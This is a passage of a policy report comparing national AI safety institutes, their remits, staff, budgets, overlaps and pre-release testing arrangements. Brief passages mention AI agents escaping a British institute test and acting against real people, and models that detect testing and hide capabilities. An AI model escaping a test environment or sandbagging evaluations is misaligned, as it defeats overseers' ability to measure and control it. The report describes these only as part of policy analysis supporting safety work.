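| European Union | Commission decision, January 2024; duties under the AI Act | Enforce the rules for general-purpose models | Code of practice for developers (July 2025) |
| France | Government announcement, 31 January 2025 | Join up existing public evaluators | Advice on settling the purpose of a test (2026) |
| Japan | Prime minister's instruction, December 2023; opened February 2024 | Write guides and methods for evaluation | Open-source evaluation tool (September 2025) |
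| South Korea | Government announcement, May 2024; opened November 2024 | Evaluate models and research their risks | Red teaming with several kinds of material (presented October 2026) |
| Singapore | Government gave the role to a university centre, May 2024 | Research on testing and safeguards | Report on tests in several languages (June 2025) |
| Australia | Government announcement, November 2025; opened early 2026 | Advise government and existing regulators | Cooperation agreement with Canada |
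| Kenya | None; a ministry takes part | Represent Kenya in the network | Swahili part of a 2025 joint test |

*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (内閣府, 2026), a draft plan from Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the Japanese institute, sorts the world's institutes into three types. In its grouping, Britain and the United States build their own ability to test AI within government, Singapore, Canada and South Korea work through researchers and open-source tools, and the EU and France rely on law and market rules. France fits poorly in the third group because its institute does not enforce any rules.

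### The European Union: testers inside a regulator

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy. Its duties range from promoting AI in hospitals to punishing developers who break the AI Act. The Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs.

When the Commission presented the office in 2024, EUbusiness reported that the AI Safety unit would identify "systemic" risks from very capable general-purpose models, and that the Regulation and Compliance unit would contribute to investigations and administer sanctions. The Act uses "systemic" to describe harms on a large scale. The testers therefore have colleagues who can act on a dangerous finding, which Wählisch found missing in institutes of the British type. The office can also demand information from developers and evaluate their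 models itself.

The office draws on experts before it uses penalties. Independent specialists drafted its code of practice with developers and others, and the code explains in detail how a company can meet the Act's general duties. A developer may decline to sign the code, but it must still meet those duties and show in some other way that it does.

Companies may become less candid with an office that can fine them. It is too early to say how serious this risk is, because the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026. The office is also short of staff, which is easier to document.

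Published figures for the office's staff differ. The Commission's page lists more than 125. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that there were more than 140, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The annual report of Japan's institute, J-AISI, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), gives a figure of about 60, perhaps because it counts only some of the units.

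When enforcement began, the safety and compliance units together had 71 people, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Those 71 people are roughly half of the office, and the rest promote research and the use of AI. With every new post filled, the two units would have about 110 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200. A Pour Demain study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

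Those targets come from people who want strong enforcement, but the office has also had trouble recruiting and keeping specialists. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two employees left for the British institute in 2025. It also compares the office's €46.5 million with the British institute's initial £100 million. A regulator with too few testers has to rely on what companies choose to tell it, and its power to demand more information is less useful if nobody on its staff knows what to request.

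Lawmakers reached a political agreement on amendments to the Act in May 2026. The Commission had proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI in recruitment, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Such a delay would give the compliance unit more time for part of its job but do little to help the safety unit, which works on general-purpose models.

### France: four agencies and no new legal entity

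France announced its institute, INESIA, in the week before an international AI summit in Paris. Indiplomacy reported at the launch that the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which coordinates security policy for the Prime Minister, leads the institute. The economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise co-leads it.

INESIA has four members (LNE, 2025). LNE is the national laboratory for measurement and testing, ANSSI is the cybersecurity agency, and Inria is the national research institute for computer science. PEReN is a team of data scientists who help French regulators examine digital platforms. INESIA has no legal personality, so its members employ the people and sign the contracts.

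The official explanation was that France already had the expertise and needed to bring it together, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*. In support of this, LNE cites its more than 15 years of measuring AI and over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. A new agency would have had to hire many of the same people away from the four bodies. Timing probably mattered too, because founding a public body can take a long time and the government wanted something to show its guests in February.

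The French government also oversold INESIA. Its dossier *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, calls the institute "une première en Europe" (a first in Europe), but Britain had founded its own more than a year earlier, and the EU AI Office was already at work in Brussels.

An institute like INESIA, made up of existing organisations, has trouble making itself and its work visible. LNE counts its evaluations as its own. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international paper on research priorities, lists its one contributor from INESIA's four members under Inria's name. The arrangement could cause problems if a member puts off a test, because each member has other work and answers to its own superiors, and INESIA has no staff of its own to finish the test. The government gave no budget or headcount for INESIA at the launch,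 so it is hard to tell how much of the members' time it can claim.

INESIA has at least produced usable advice under its own name, such as the recommendation to settle which decision a test will inform before running it. Writing guidance together suits its four member bodies, which know different parts of the subject. It would be harder for them to test an unreleased model quickly while handling both classified material and a company's secrets.

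### Japan: a small institute with many supervisors

Fumio Kishida, then Prime Minister, asked for a Japanese institute in December 2023, and it opened two months later. It started quickly because it moved into IPA, a public agency for information technology, and borrowed staff from IPA and from RIKEN, a large research institute. IPA still hosts the institute but has since changed its English name from the Information-technology Promotion Agency to the Innovation Platform Agency, keeping the same initials.

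Twelve ministries and agencies and five research organisations take part in Japan's institute, according to J-AISI (2026). A council under the Cabinet Office sets policy, and a steering committee under the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, decides on projects. Murakami is also a senior executive of the insurance group Sompo Holdings. Her dual role keeps her close to companies that use AI, but it will look less appropriate if the institute starts testing developers' unreleased models.

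Most of its output is practical guidance for business, including guides to evaluation, red teaming, data quality and the work of a company's chief AI officer. In September 2025 it released an open-source tool that turns two of the guides into ready-made test questions and data, because companies had found it hard to do this themselves. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements.

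Japan's Cabinet Office wrote in its April 2026 plan that J-AISI had neither the researchers nor the equipment to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. According to the plan, NEC and other contractors had made an automated tool that the institute published under its own name. The institute had also given other countries data for making Japanese-language models safer, presenting it as its own work although the National Institute of Informatics had prepared it. Nobody at J-AISI was checking models for back doors or deliberate malfunctions. The Cabinet Office concluded that the institute had only been producing guides for companies.

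J-AISI blamed a shortage of people and money. It had 31 staff, including those on loan, and ¥380 million (about $2.5 million) from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. It also sees a problem in its structure, describing itself as a "virtual organization" whose participants have different rules for handling information, with so many layers of governance that it struggles to respond promptly. Civil service pay makes hiring even harder. France's four agencies could easily run into the same difficulties.

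Japan is now spending far more. Its supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion, around $59 million, to strengthen the institute. That brings Japan's funding close to Britain's for at least one year, though part of the money pays another research body to study the safety of robots that work beside people.

Staff numbers will take longer to grow. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for 200 people, to match Britain, but the Cabinet Office's roadmap sets targets of 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. The office asked ministries to lend 13 officials and planned to recruit more researchers. Takaichi's party also wants the institute to be free to pay above civil service rates, and wants the Cabinet Office to share supervision of it, which would require a change in the law.

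By the summer of 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office had drafted a revised national AI plan that would also give the institute a different kind of work. The institute would actively evaluate high-performance AI to prevent threats to national security, and would collect information on how good models are at cyber operations. It has had a cooperation agreement with Anthropic on evaluation methods and tools since October 2025, but now needs people who can use them.

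### South Korea: an institute with a law behind it

The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory, hosts South Korea's AI safety institute, which has its offices in Seongnam, south of Seoul. An encyclopedia article, *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, gives a planned staff of at least 30 and a tentative budget of 10 to 20 million won a year. The budget figure must be a mistake, probably for billions of won, since 20 million won is about $14,000, too little to pay one researcher for a year.

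South Korea's institute differs from the others with a host in its legal position, because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an institute of this kind under the science ministry. A minister could still withhold its funding, but could not change the law in a press statement, which is how the US centre's remit was changed. Its host, ETRI, also gives it engineers and laboratories nearby. But ETRI develops AI itself and so has an interest in the technology's success. There is no public sign that this has affected the institute's findings.

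Thirty researchers and engineers from the Japanese and South Korean institutes met on 8 and 9 October 2026 for the institutes' first joint technical workshop, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬 2026), an article on a Japanese news site. The Koreans presented their policy research, model evaluations and multimodal red teaming, which combines different kinds of material, such as images and text. Japan's institute plans to extend its guidance to multimodal models, so the exchange should save it some work.

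### Singapore: a university institute and a state that convenes

Singapore's government gave the role of national institute to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre started in 2022 with S$50 million of public money for research on technologies that make digital systems more trustworthy. A university can publish freely and hire researchers on academic terms, and the institute's reports on testing models in different languages are public.

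Singapore's best-known contribution to the field, however, is the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which it held on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July, presents the outcome and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

Five of the 14 people on the steering committee work for Chinese organisations, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The contributors include people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU AI Office are also listed, but nobody from the US centre is. All took part as individuals, which makes it easier for employees of Chinese or American companies to sign and means their signatures commit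 nobody else.

The paper sorts research into four areas. *Risk assessment* includes better tests of what models can do. *Development* is about building systems that do what their designers intended. *Control* is about monitoring a system in use and stepping in when it goes wrong. *Societal resilience* became a separate area in 2026, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It includes faster repair of software faults and wider screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

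The paper estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it, so the priorities include methods that permanently remove dangerous knowledge and tests to check that nobody can easily put it back. They also include evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide what it can do.

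Another item under risk assessment is secure infrastructure for evaluations. In the month of publication, AI agents got out of a test at the British institute and acted against real people. The item may have seemed routine when the participants met in May, before the incident.

A companion report on AI agents proposes ten principles, including that an agent should have only the access it needs and that people should be able to interrupt it. For each principle, the report compares governance frameworks from several jurisdictions, including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, and describes what companies do in practice. A developer who sells in several of those markets could use the comparison straight away.

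Casper and Mindermann argue that companies and countries that compete on capabilities often share an interest in risk management research, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. The long list of Chinese and American names is fair evidence of this. But agreeing on what to study is much easier than agreeing on what to forbid. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and they think developers also need stronger incentives to use them, but a convener can't provide those incentives.

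Most of the secretariat came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency for the digital sector. The rest came from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Nanyang Technological University had a seat on the steering committee, but the list of contributors does not mention the national institute by name. It does include people from the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a separate organisation. Because the university does the research and a government agency does the diplomacy, an outsider may struggle to tell which of them to approach.

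### Australia and Kenya: the lighter arrangements

Australia's government announced its institute in November 2025 and opened it in early 2026, inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institute has A$29.9 million (about US$20 million) and works on research, engineering, and policy and governance. Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute* describes it as a technical hub alongside the existing regulators. Around the time it opened, the government was still recruiting a general manager and a head of research and testing.

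The regulators for privacy, consumer protection and medicines keep their own powers and call on the institute when they need technical help. This is a cheap way to start, but it depends on the institute having enough experts to help several regulators at once. By May 2026, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (QOSHE, 2026) was already calling for an increase in funding to as much as A$100 million a year. The column described that sum as a rounding error in a federal budget of A$735 billion, of which it would be about 0.014 per cent. Its argument is largely economic, that Australia could lead a fast-growing industry, and it would be more persuasive if the institute had already published some evaluations of its own.

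A government can join the network without a separate institute. A ministry represents Kenya, which has published no budget or staff figures for the work.

Kenya's membership is useful to the network because safeguards that developers have tested mainly in English may work less well in other languages, and the joint test of 2025 included Swahili. Kenya is also the only African member. Membership gives Kenya contact with foreign experts at almost no cost. But officials who also have to handle the rest of a ministry's work can't examine every new model when it comes out, and the ministry has no laboratory of its own to settle questions on which the experts disagree.

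### India: a hub with universities around it

India's government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that also pays for computing power, data sets and start-ups. The institute has a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small central team sets the direction while universities, such as the Indian Institutes of Technology, and other partners do the research. The projects include detecting deepfakes and making a model forget part of what it has learned.

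On paper, this is close to the Canadian model, with similar strengths and weaknesses. The Indian government puts more weight than most on local languages and social conditions, where foreign tests are least likely to help. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 give the institute technical and advisory tasks and leave enforcement to existing regulators.

The main formal difference between India and Canada is that India does not belong to the network, though it has links to it in practice. According to J-AISI, the network held its fifth meeting in India in February 2026, during the Indian government's AI Impact Summit. An official from India's electronics and IT ministry also contributed to the Singapore Consensus. But India does not have a member's role in planning the joint tests and agreeing on the methods.

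### China: an association that represents laboratories

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in public in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a coalition of organisations that already worked on AI, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry.

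CnAISDA is structured a little like INESIA, since both bring together existing bodies. But the French government runs INESIA and has told it to evaluate AI, whereas CnAISDA's main function so far has been to represent Chinese experts in discussions with foreigners. Its members test models and publish research under their own names. Several of them are state institutions, so the association could hardly exist against the government's wishes, but that doesn't make it a government evaluator.

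Bodies other than CnAISDA run China's official controls on AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, a regulator, requires companies to carry out a security assessment and register before they offer certain generative AI services to the public. The assessments focus on political content as well as on safety as the network's members use the term. A foreign institute that wanted to exchange information about official testing would have to talk to that regulator or its technical advisers, and CnAISDA could at most introduce them.

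People may also confuse its name with that of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025 as an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai.

The Singapore Consensus shows how scientific contact works while China is outside the network. Its contributors included people from Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Qi Zhi and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, none of whom appeared under the association's name. Whether the network should admit China is disputed, but a researcher who wants to discuss how to test a model can reach the individual laboratories more easily than any national body.

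### New and reorganised bodies in 2026

Australia's institute was the new one in 2026, and Germany's decision in June is the clearest sign that another will follow. None of the seven members described here seems to have changed its name during the year.

Japan's institute has reorganised. Its annual report of March 2026 describes six teams, including separate ones for standards and for contact with industry. By July it had three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. The change fits the government's wish for the institute to test models itself. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, the institute is expected to spend fiscal 2026 building an environment for evaluations and to begin the evaluations afterwards, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright.

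## Comparing the remits and finding the overlaps

The British and Japanese institutes both officially evaluate AI, but Britain's has frontier models attack simulated company networks, while Japan's has mostly written guides for businesses. Official descriptions are therefore a poor basis for comparing institutes unless each task is checked against published work.

### How to read a mandate

A comparison of remits can start with each institute's newest official text, since a founding document may list tasks that a minister has since dropped. The reader can sort the verbs in that text into six functions: test, fund, advise, set standards, represent and enforce. The reader can then look for a public example of each function.

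The remit on NIST's page is for the US centre to "lead" unclassified evaluations but only to "assist industry" with voluntary standards, so it would be wrong to describe the centre as setting standards.

An institute's published work can also reveal functions that its written remit leaves out. The AI Security Institute's home page lists its tasks as monitoring AI development, evaluating risks, improving safeguards, working with developers, informing policymakers and sharing findings with allies. The list leaves out paying outside researchers, which the institute does through the Alignment Project.

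In its 2024 mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The paragraph on each priority contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the members promised to act only "in line with our mandates". The statement therefore gave members no tasks beyond those their own governments had already given them.

Readers checking the published work can easily credit an institute with something a partner did. Contractors, for example, built the testing tool for Japan's institute. Readers can just as easily assume that an institute is inactive when its work is secret, since the US centre can share findings inside the government without publishing them.

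The gap between having a safety body and being able to test AI systems extends beyond the network. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group with a co-lead from Cambridge, compares 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The comparison relies on public information, so it too may miss secret work.

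### What members have been told to do, and what they have done

In the table, "both" means a function is in the member's remit or current plans and a public example exists. "Written" means only the first is true, and "done" means only the second is. The testing column counts tests a member ran or led, not joint exercises it only joined. A dash means neither was found, which for the smaller members may only reflect how little they publish.

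| Member | Test | Fund outside research | Advise or guide | Work on formal standards | Enforce | Risks in the remit or plans | Risks in public work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Both | Done | Both | Written | – | Weapons, cyber-attacks, crime, loss of control | The same, plus persuasion and effects on work |
| United States | Both | – | Both | Written | – | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign back doors | Cyber and biological risks, mainly in Chinese models |
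| Canada | Written | Both | Both | – | – | Synthetic content, fraud, loss of human oversight | Deepfakes, disinformation, dialect bias, AI agents |
| European Union | Written | Written | Both | Written | Written | "Systemic" risks of general-purpose models | The same, in the code of practice |
| France | Written | – | Both | – | – | No list | Evaluation in general |
| Japan | Written | – | Both | Written | – | Weapons, cyber-attacks, deepfakes, copyright | Business use in general |
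| South Korea | Both | – | – | – | – | Advanced AI in general | Attacks that combine images and text |
| Singapore | Both | – | – | – | – | Testing and safeguards in general | Failures in different languages |
| Australia | Written | – | Written | – | – | Advanced AI in general | None yet |
| Kenya | – | – | – | – | – | None | Swahili, in a joint test |

Only four of the ten members have run or led a test that is public. The members looked more alike in 2024, when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared their stated plans in *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. The paper lists nine functions and finds that most members planned to focus on the same seven, from technical research to promoting safety guidelines abroad. Only the EU planned to investigate breaches of the law, and that is still the case. Many of the other plans have not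 yet led to any public work.

All ten represent their governments in the network, so the table has no column for that role, but they interpret it differently. The Canadian institute says on its home page that it will coordinate efforts with international partners. In February 2026 NIST wrote that the US centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, so officials would be wrong to treat it as a neutral technical partner.

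### One subject in three countries: cyber risk

The remits are easier to compare on a single subject, so this table shows who does what about AI models that can help people break into computers.

| Question | United Kingdom | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may test? | The institute | The centre (unclassified tests); the Treasury, NSA and CISA (classified benchmarks) | The institute, through joint tests and the National Research Council |
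| Who funds research? | The institute, mostly through its own staff | The centre's remit includes no grants | The institute, through CIFAR and the National Research Council |
| Who writes guidance? | The National Cyber Security Centre for organisations; the institute for developers and evaluators | The centre for developers and evaluators; CISA for owners of networks | The institute for developers, users and the public |
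| Who can compel a developer? | Nobody at the institute | Nobody at the centre; the Commerce Department has export controls | Nobody at the institute |

In Britain, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre both work on the risk of AI-enabled hacking, but their tasks rarely overlap. If a developer were about to release a model that was unusually good at hacking, the institute could test it on its cyber ranges with the developer's agreement, and the Centre could then advise organisations on how to protect themselves.

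In the United States, two sets of testers could examine the developer's model. The centre could do so under a voluntary agreement, and the June executive order provides for classified tests of the same skills. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the agencies running those classified tests must consult NIST's director, but the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), thinks the new assessments may build on the centre's existing ones, which would spare developers some repetition.

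Canada's institute would probably need outside help with testing. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's home page names synthetic content, fraud, dangerous systems and systems that hinder human oversight as risks, but not cyber-attacks as such. The government can still ask the National Research Council for cyber projects. The quickest way to get help might be through the UK. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), which announces the October agreement, describes a partnership that combines Canadian research with British testing.

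None of the three institutes is the only source of advice on cyber risk in its own country. In June 2026 the Five Eyes countries told organisations to treat AI as a core cyber security risk and to use it in their defences, according to Global News' *Five Eyes issue ‘call to action’*. That advice, or the national cyber agency's, is a good starting point for a company that wants to protect its network. An institute's guidance is more useful to people who build and test models. The US centre has recently added advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, according to NIST.

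American export controls are a crude way to compel AI developers, because they can force a company to withdraw a model, as Anthropic had to do in June, but withdrawing a model doesn't test it.

### When two members test the same model

The British and American bodies both tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on cyber tasks. The US centre put it about four months behind the leading American models. The British institute found that it and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap the institute measured was six to ten months.

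The second test was useful because it repeated the first. The US centre's remit includes monitoring competition with foreign rivals, so a Chinese developer might dismiss an unflattering American score. A similar result from London is harder to dismiss, especially because the two teams reached it separately. The second test also required nothing from the developer, because anyone can download GLM-5.2.

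Repeating tests of an unreleased closed model takes more work. The developer has to arrange secure access and answer questions for each government, perhaps in the last weeks before a launch. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), an academic proposal for new institutions, predicts that companies will resist repeated evaluations that provide the same evidence. Companies have a commercial interest in fewer tests, but the objection is fair when a second test has no realistic chance of changing anyone's mind.

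### Shared ground with agencies at home

Two agencies can work on the same risk without getting in each other's way, as the British institute and the National Cyber Security Centre do. Conflict is more likely when both are assigned to do the same kind of work on the same thing.

The American agencies come close to that. The centre and the NSA both measure how well models hack, and the only clear boundary between them is whether the test is classified. Austin and Barsky (2026), two lawyers at Holland & Knight, think the June order gives the NSA and the Treasury "central oversight roles". If the classified and unclassified tests disagree, the NSA's result would probably be the one that counts, because the order gives the NSA's director the decision on a model's status.

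Britain may soon have a milder version of the problem in standards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a study from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that in 2024 the AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute, did most of the country's work on AI standards, while the AI safety institute largely left the subject alone. The safety institute now has money for technical standards too. It could supply test methods while the hub represents British interests in the formal committees, but the government would have to decide on that division of work.

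### Shared ground with international bodies

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large democracies, produced a code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima process. Under the code, developers should "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle", but it gives little guidance on how. The G7 turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich countries on policy, to make the code more specific. CSIS thought the network could supply the missing test methods. This division makes sense because diplomats can agree that developers should evaluate a model but usually can't design the evaluation.

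The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI that covers some of the same subjects as the international safety report, which Britain started and Yoshua Bengio leads. The IAPS study warned in 2024 that such efforts could duplicate each other, and suggested combining some of them under the network and a widely representative body such as the UN. *Safer together*, an article based on work by the non-profit The Future Society, is more cautious and recommends that the network work with the UN selectively, to protect the network's independence and technical focus. The UN represents countries that the network leaves out, including China, but a panel answerable to nearly every government is unlikely to respond to a new model within days.

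The network's overlap with formal standards bodies is closer, because both write down how to do things. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards that customers can put in contracts and auditors can check. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, argues that ISO's processes are slow compared with the pace of AI and that the institutes should take the lead on risk thresholds and test methods.

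NAAIMES (2026), the network's July best-practice document, is a step towards shared standards. Its advice is voluntary, and the network can revise it quickly. If a practice still works after a few years, a standards body could adopt it. AISI hopes its own work with developers will lead to something similar. Members may promote rival texts, though, because the US centre's remit calls for American "dominance" of international standards.

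Another body may be created. Prime Minister Mark Carney and Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, have been promoting a "global technology stability board", Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* reported on 3 December 2026. Whether the board would duplicate the network depends on what work it does. It could use the network's findings if it coordinated governments' responses to emergencies, but if it evaluated models, it would have to recruit from the same few experts. CSIS similarly complained in 2024 that the growing number of AI initiatives all demanded time from a few knowledgeable officials.

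### Whether to duplicate or specialise

Institutes may duplicate each other's tests to check the results independently, or because languages and laws differ between countries. A Japanese institute, for example, has reason to test for copyright problems under Japanese law, where the same method may give a different answer than it does elsewhere.

Duplicating work can also protect institutes when politics disrupts cooperation. *Safer together* warned in 2024 that political shifts or diplomatic tensions could stop institutes from collaborating, so relying on a partner for critical work could be damaging. Such a disruption occurred in September 2026, when the British institute lost early access to American models for 17 days. The White House wanted to make sure the systems were secure before partners received them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models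 From British Testers* (2026). A government that depended on British results could have had none for a model released during those 17 days.

But a second institute would have helped only if it had kept its own access. Most leading closed models come from a few American companies, so a single request from the US government could cut off every foreign tester. Having ten institutes therefore protects early access much less than it might seem. Their trained staff, private test questions and ability to examine a model after release would still be useful.

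Specialisation saves scarce staff and computing power. If every small institute built its own cyber range, most would be poor. CSIS also argued that equal responsibilities would pressure members to contribute before they were ready.

Members could decide case by case whether to repeat each other's tests. A second test is worth doing when a mistake would be dangerous and the other team has a different method, language or political interest. Few members need to build their own version of a general tool such as Inspect, which Britain gives away.

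### Proposals for dividing the work

CSIS proposed that members contribute according to their strengths. The United States, Britain and Singapore would take on more, while newer members such as Kenya and Australia would have specialised roles. Microsoft paid for the CSIS paper, and the US centre now tests Microsoft's models, but nothing in this proposal obviously favours the company.

Two years later, the British part of the plan looks realistic, but the American part doesn't. When CSIS was writing, the Biden administration had asked Congress for another $47.7 million for the institute and related AI work. The US centre now runs on about $10 million a year and would struggle to lead several projects at once.

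The IAPS study suggested dividing the work by national advantage. Japan and the Netherlands, which are important to the supply of computer chips, could study how to govern computing power. Britain and Canada could concentrate on research, and the EU and Brazil on regulation. The EU does have the role suggested for it, and Canada's is close. But the Netherlands and Brazil are not members of the network, and Japan's government wants its institute to test models for threats to national security. Governments set up these institutes mainly to answer their own questions, so a plan that ignores those questions will make little progress.

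*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes dividing research among the institutes by topic. One institute might work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, while another measures how much models help people with biology. Canada's university researchers could work on interpretability, because much of it needs no secret information. The biology work suits Britain or the United States better, because their testers can draw on classified knowledge.

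Dividing the work by region might help countries that cannot afford their own institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) calls for an African institute to serve as a hub for the whole continent, with access to enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Kenya's ministry is far from able to do this now, so several governments or donors would have to share the cost. The hub could start with work on local languages, where it would have an immediate advantage over the institute in London.

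*Safer together* also raises the possibility of members recognising each other's evaluations, so that a model tested in one country would have credibility in all of them. Mutual recognition works for many products because a laboratory certifies that they meet a standard. The British institute refuses to certify any model as safe, so other members would have no certificate to recognise. They could accept its measurements if they knew which version of the model it had tested, with which safeguards and how much computing power. Each government would still judge for itself whether the risk was acceptable.

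Cavanaugh and Camilleri look for a specialism for the British institute that would survive another loss of early access to models. They suggest that it work with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, on verification or on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. The work would suit the institute's engineers, and much of it can be done without unreleased models. But the government would have to accept fewer pre-release tests or pay for more staff.

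The Canadian-British partnership is the most practical division of labour so far, since it starts from work each side already does. Its success will depend on whether Canadian research ends up in British evaluations, and whether Canadian ministers get the results in time to use them.

### Signs of a bad remit

A remit is probably too broad if the tasks have grown faster than the staff. In December 2025 the US centre was preparing for seventeen tasks under the White House's AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. It was recruiting, inviting guest researchers and looking for non-profit partners to help. Its budget of $10 million a year comes to less than $600,000 per task, even if the centre did nothing else. Outsiders also encourage broad remits. Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International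 Governance*, record that experts at an Oxford workshop suggested a wide variety of functions for the institutes. A founder given such a list should ask which tasks no existing agency can do.

A thin remit is harder to spot because it can sound ambitious. One sign is a text full of "support" and "promote" with no named product, deadline or person in charge. Another is a body that can join meetings but has nobody free to do the work agreed there, which is a risk with Kenya's arrangement.

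A body that must both find AI's risks and promote the AI industry often has conflicting aims. In March 2026, NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that the US centre's five focus areas included secure deployment, spreading AI through the American economy and shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". If the centre found a serious flaw in a leading American model, publishing the finding would warn customers but could also send foreign buyers elsewhere.

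Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, saw no conflict. She told CSIS that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". CSIS compared the centre to the US road safety agency, whose crash tests help buyers choose a car and give manufacturers a reason to build safer ones. The comparison is a good one, but the agency publishes ratings for bad cars as well as good ones. The US centre does not have to publish what it finds, so the customers whose trust is at stake may never learn of a poor result.

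Founders can avoid much of the problem by giving the job of promoting AI to another body, as Britain did in 2023. If one body must do both promotion and safety work, its remit should state which duty comes first when they conflict.

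## Getting models to test

The US centre could test GLM-5.2 by downloading it. Closed models are harder to get because they run on computers that the developer controls. An institute that wants to examine one before release needs the developer's help, and the kind of help determines what it can find out.

### The steps of a test

The institute and the developer first have to agree which version of the model the testers will get, when they will get it and what the developer may record. Every test question passes through the developer's servers, so a company that kept the questions could train its next model on them and spoil the test. Some questions may also draw on secret knowledge of weapons or hacking. In its early lessons, the AI Security Institute suggests that companies guarantee not to log what testers type.

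The institute does as much of the work as possible before the model arrives. It designs, reviews and approves the experiments, and drafts the report with gaps for the results. This saves days when a launch is close, and makes it harder for testers to decide afterwards which results to emphasise.

To keep its work secret, the institute gives a code name to each major company and another to each pre-release exercise. Only people on a named list can see the material for their part of the work. The institute also has specialists try to break into its systems. Removing a model's safeguards or training it further during testing may make it more dangerous than the version the developer sent, so the institute has to protect the modified versions too.

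The institute tests in stages, so the time it needs depends on the first results. The automated stage takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting. Manual testing can add another one to two weeks, and a third stage, for the most serious cases, takes several more. Testing a model through all three stages could take well over a month. The institute has considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar version of the model, but nobody has settled how similar it would have to be.

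The testers then report to the developer, ideally while it can still change the model, and the developer decides what to do about the findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

The institute does not have to publish its findings, and some become public only as a trend. In September Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That figure is useful for government planning, but customers can't use it to assess a particular product.

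### What each form of access shows

Testers rarely have to choose a single form of access, and the institute wants several at once.

| Access | What testers can learn | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
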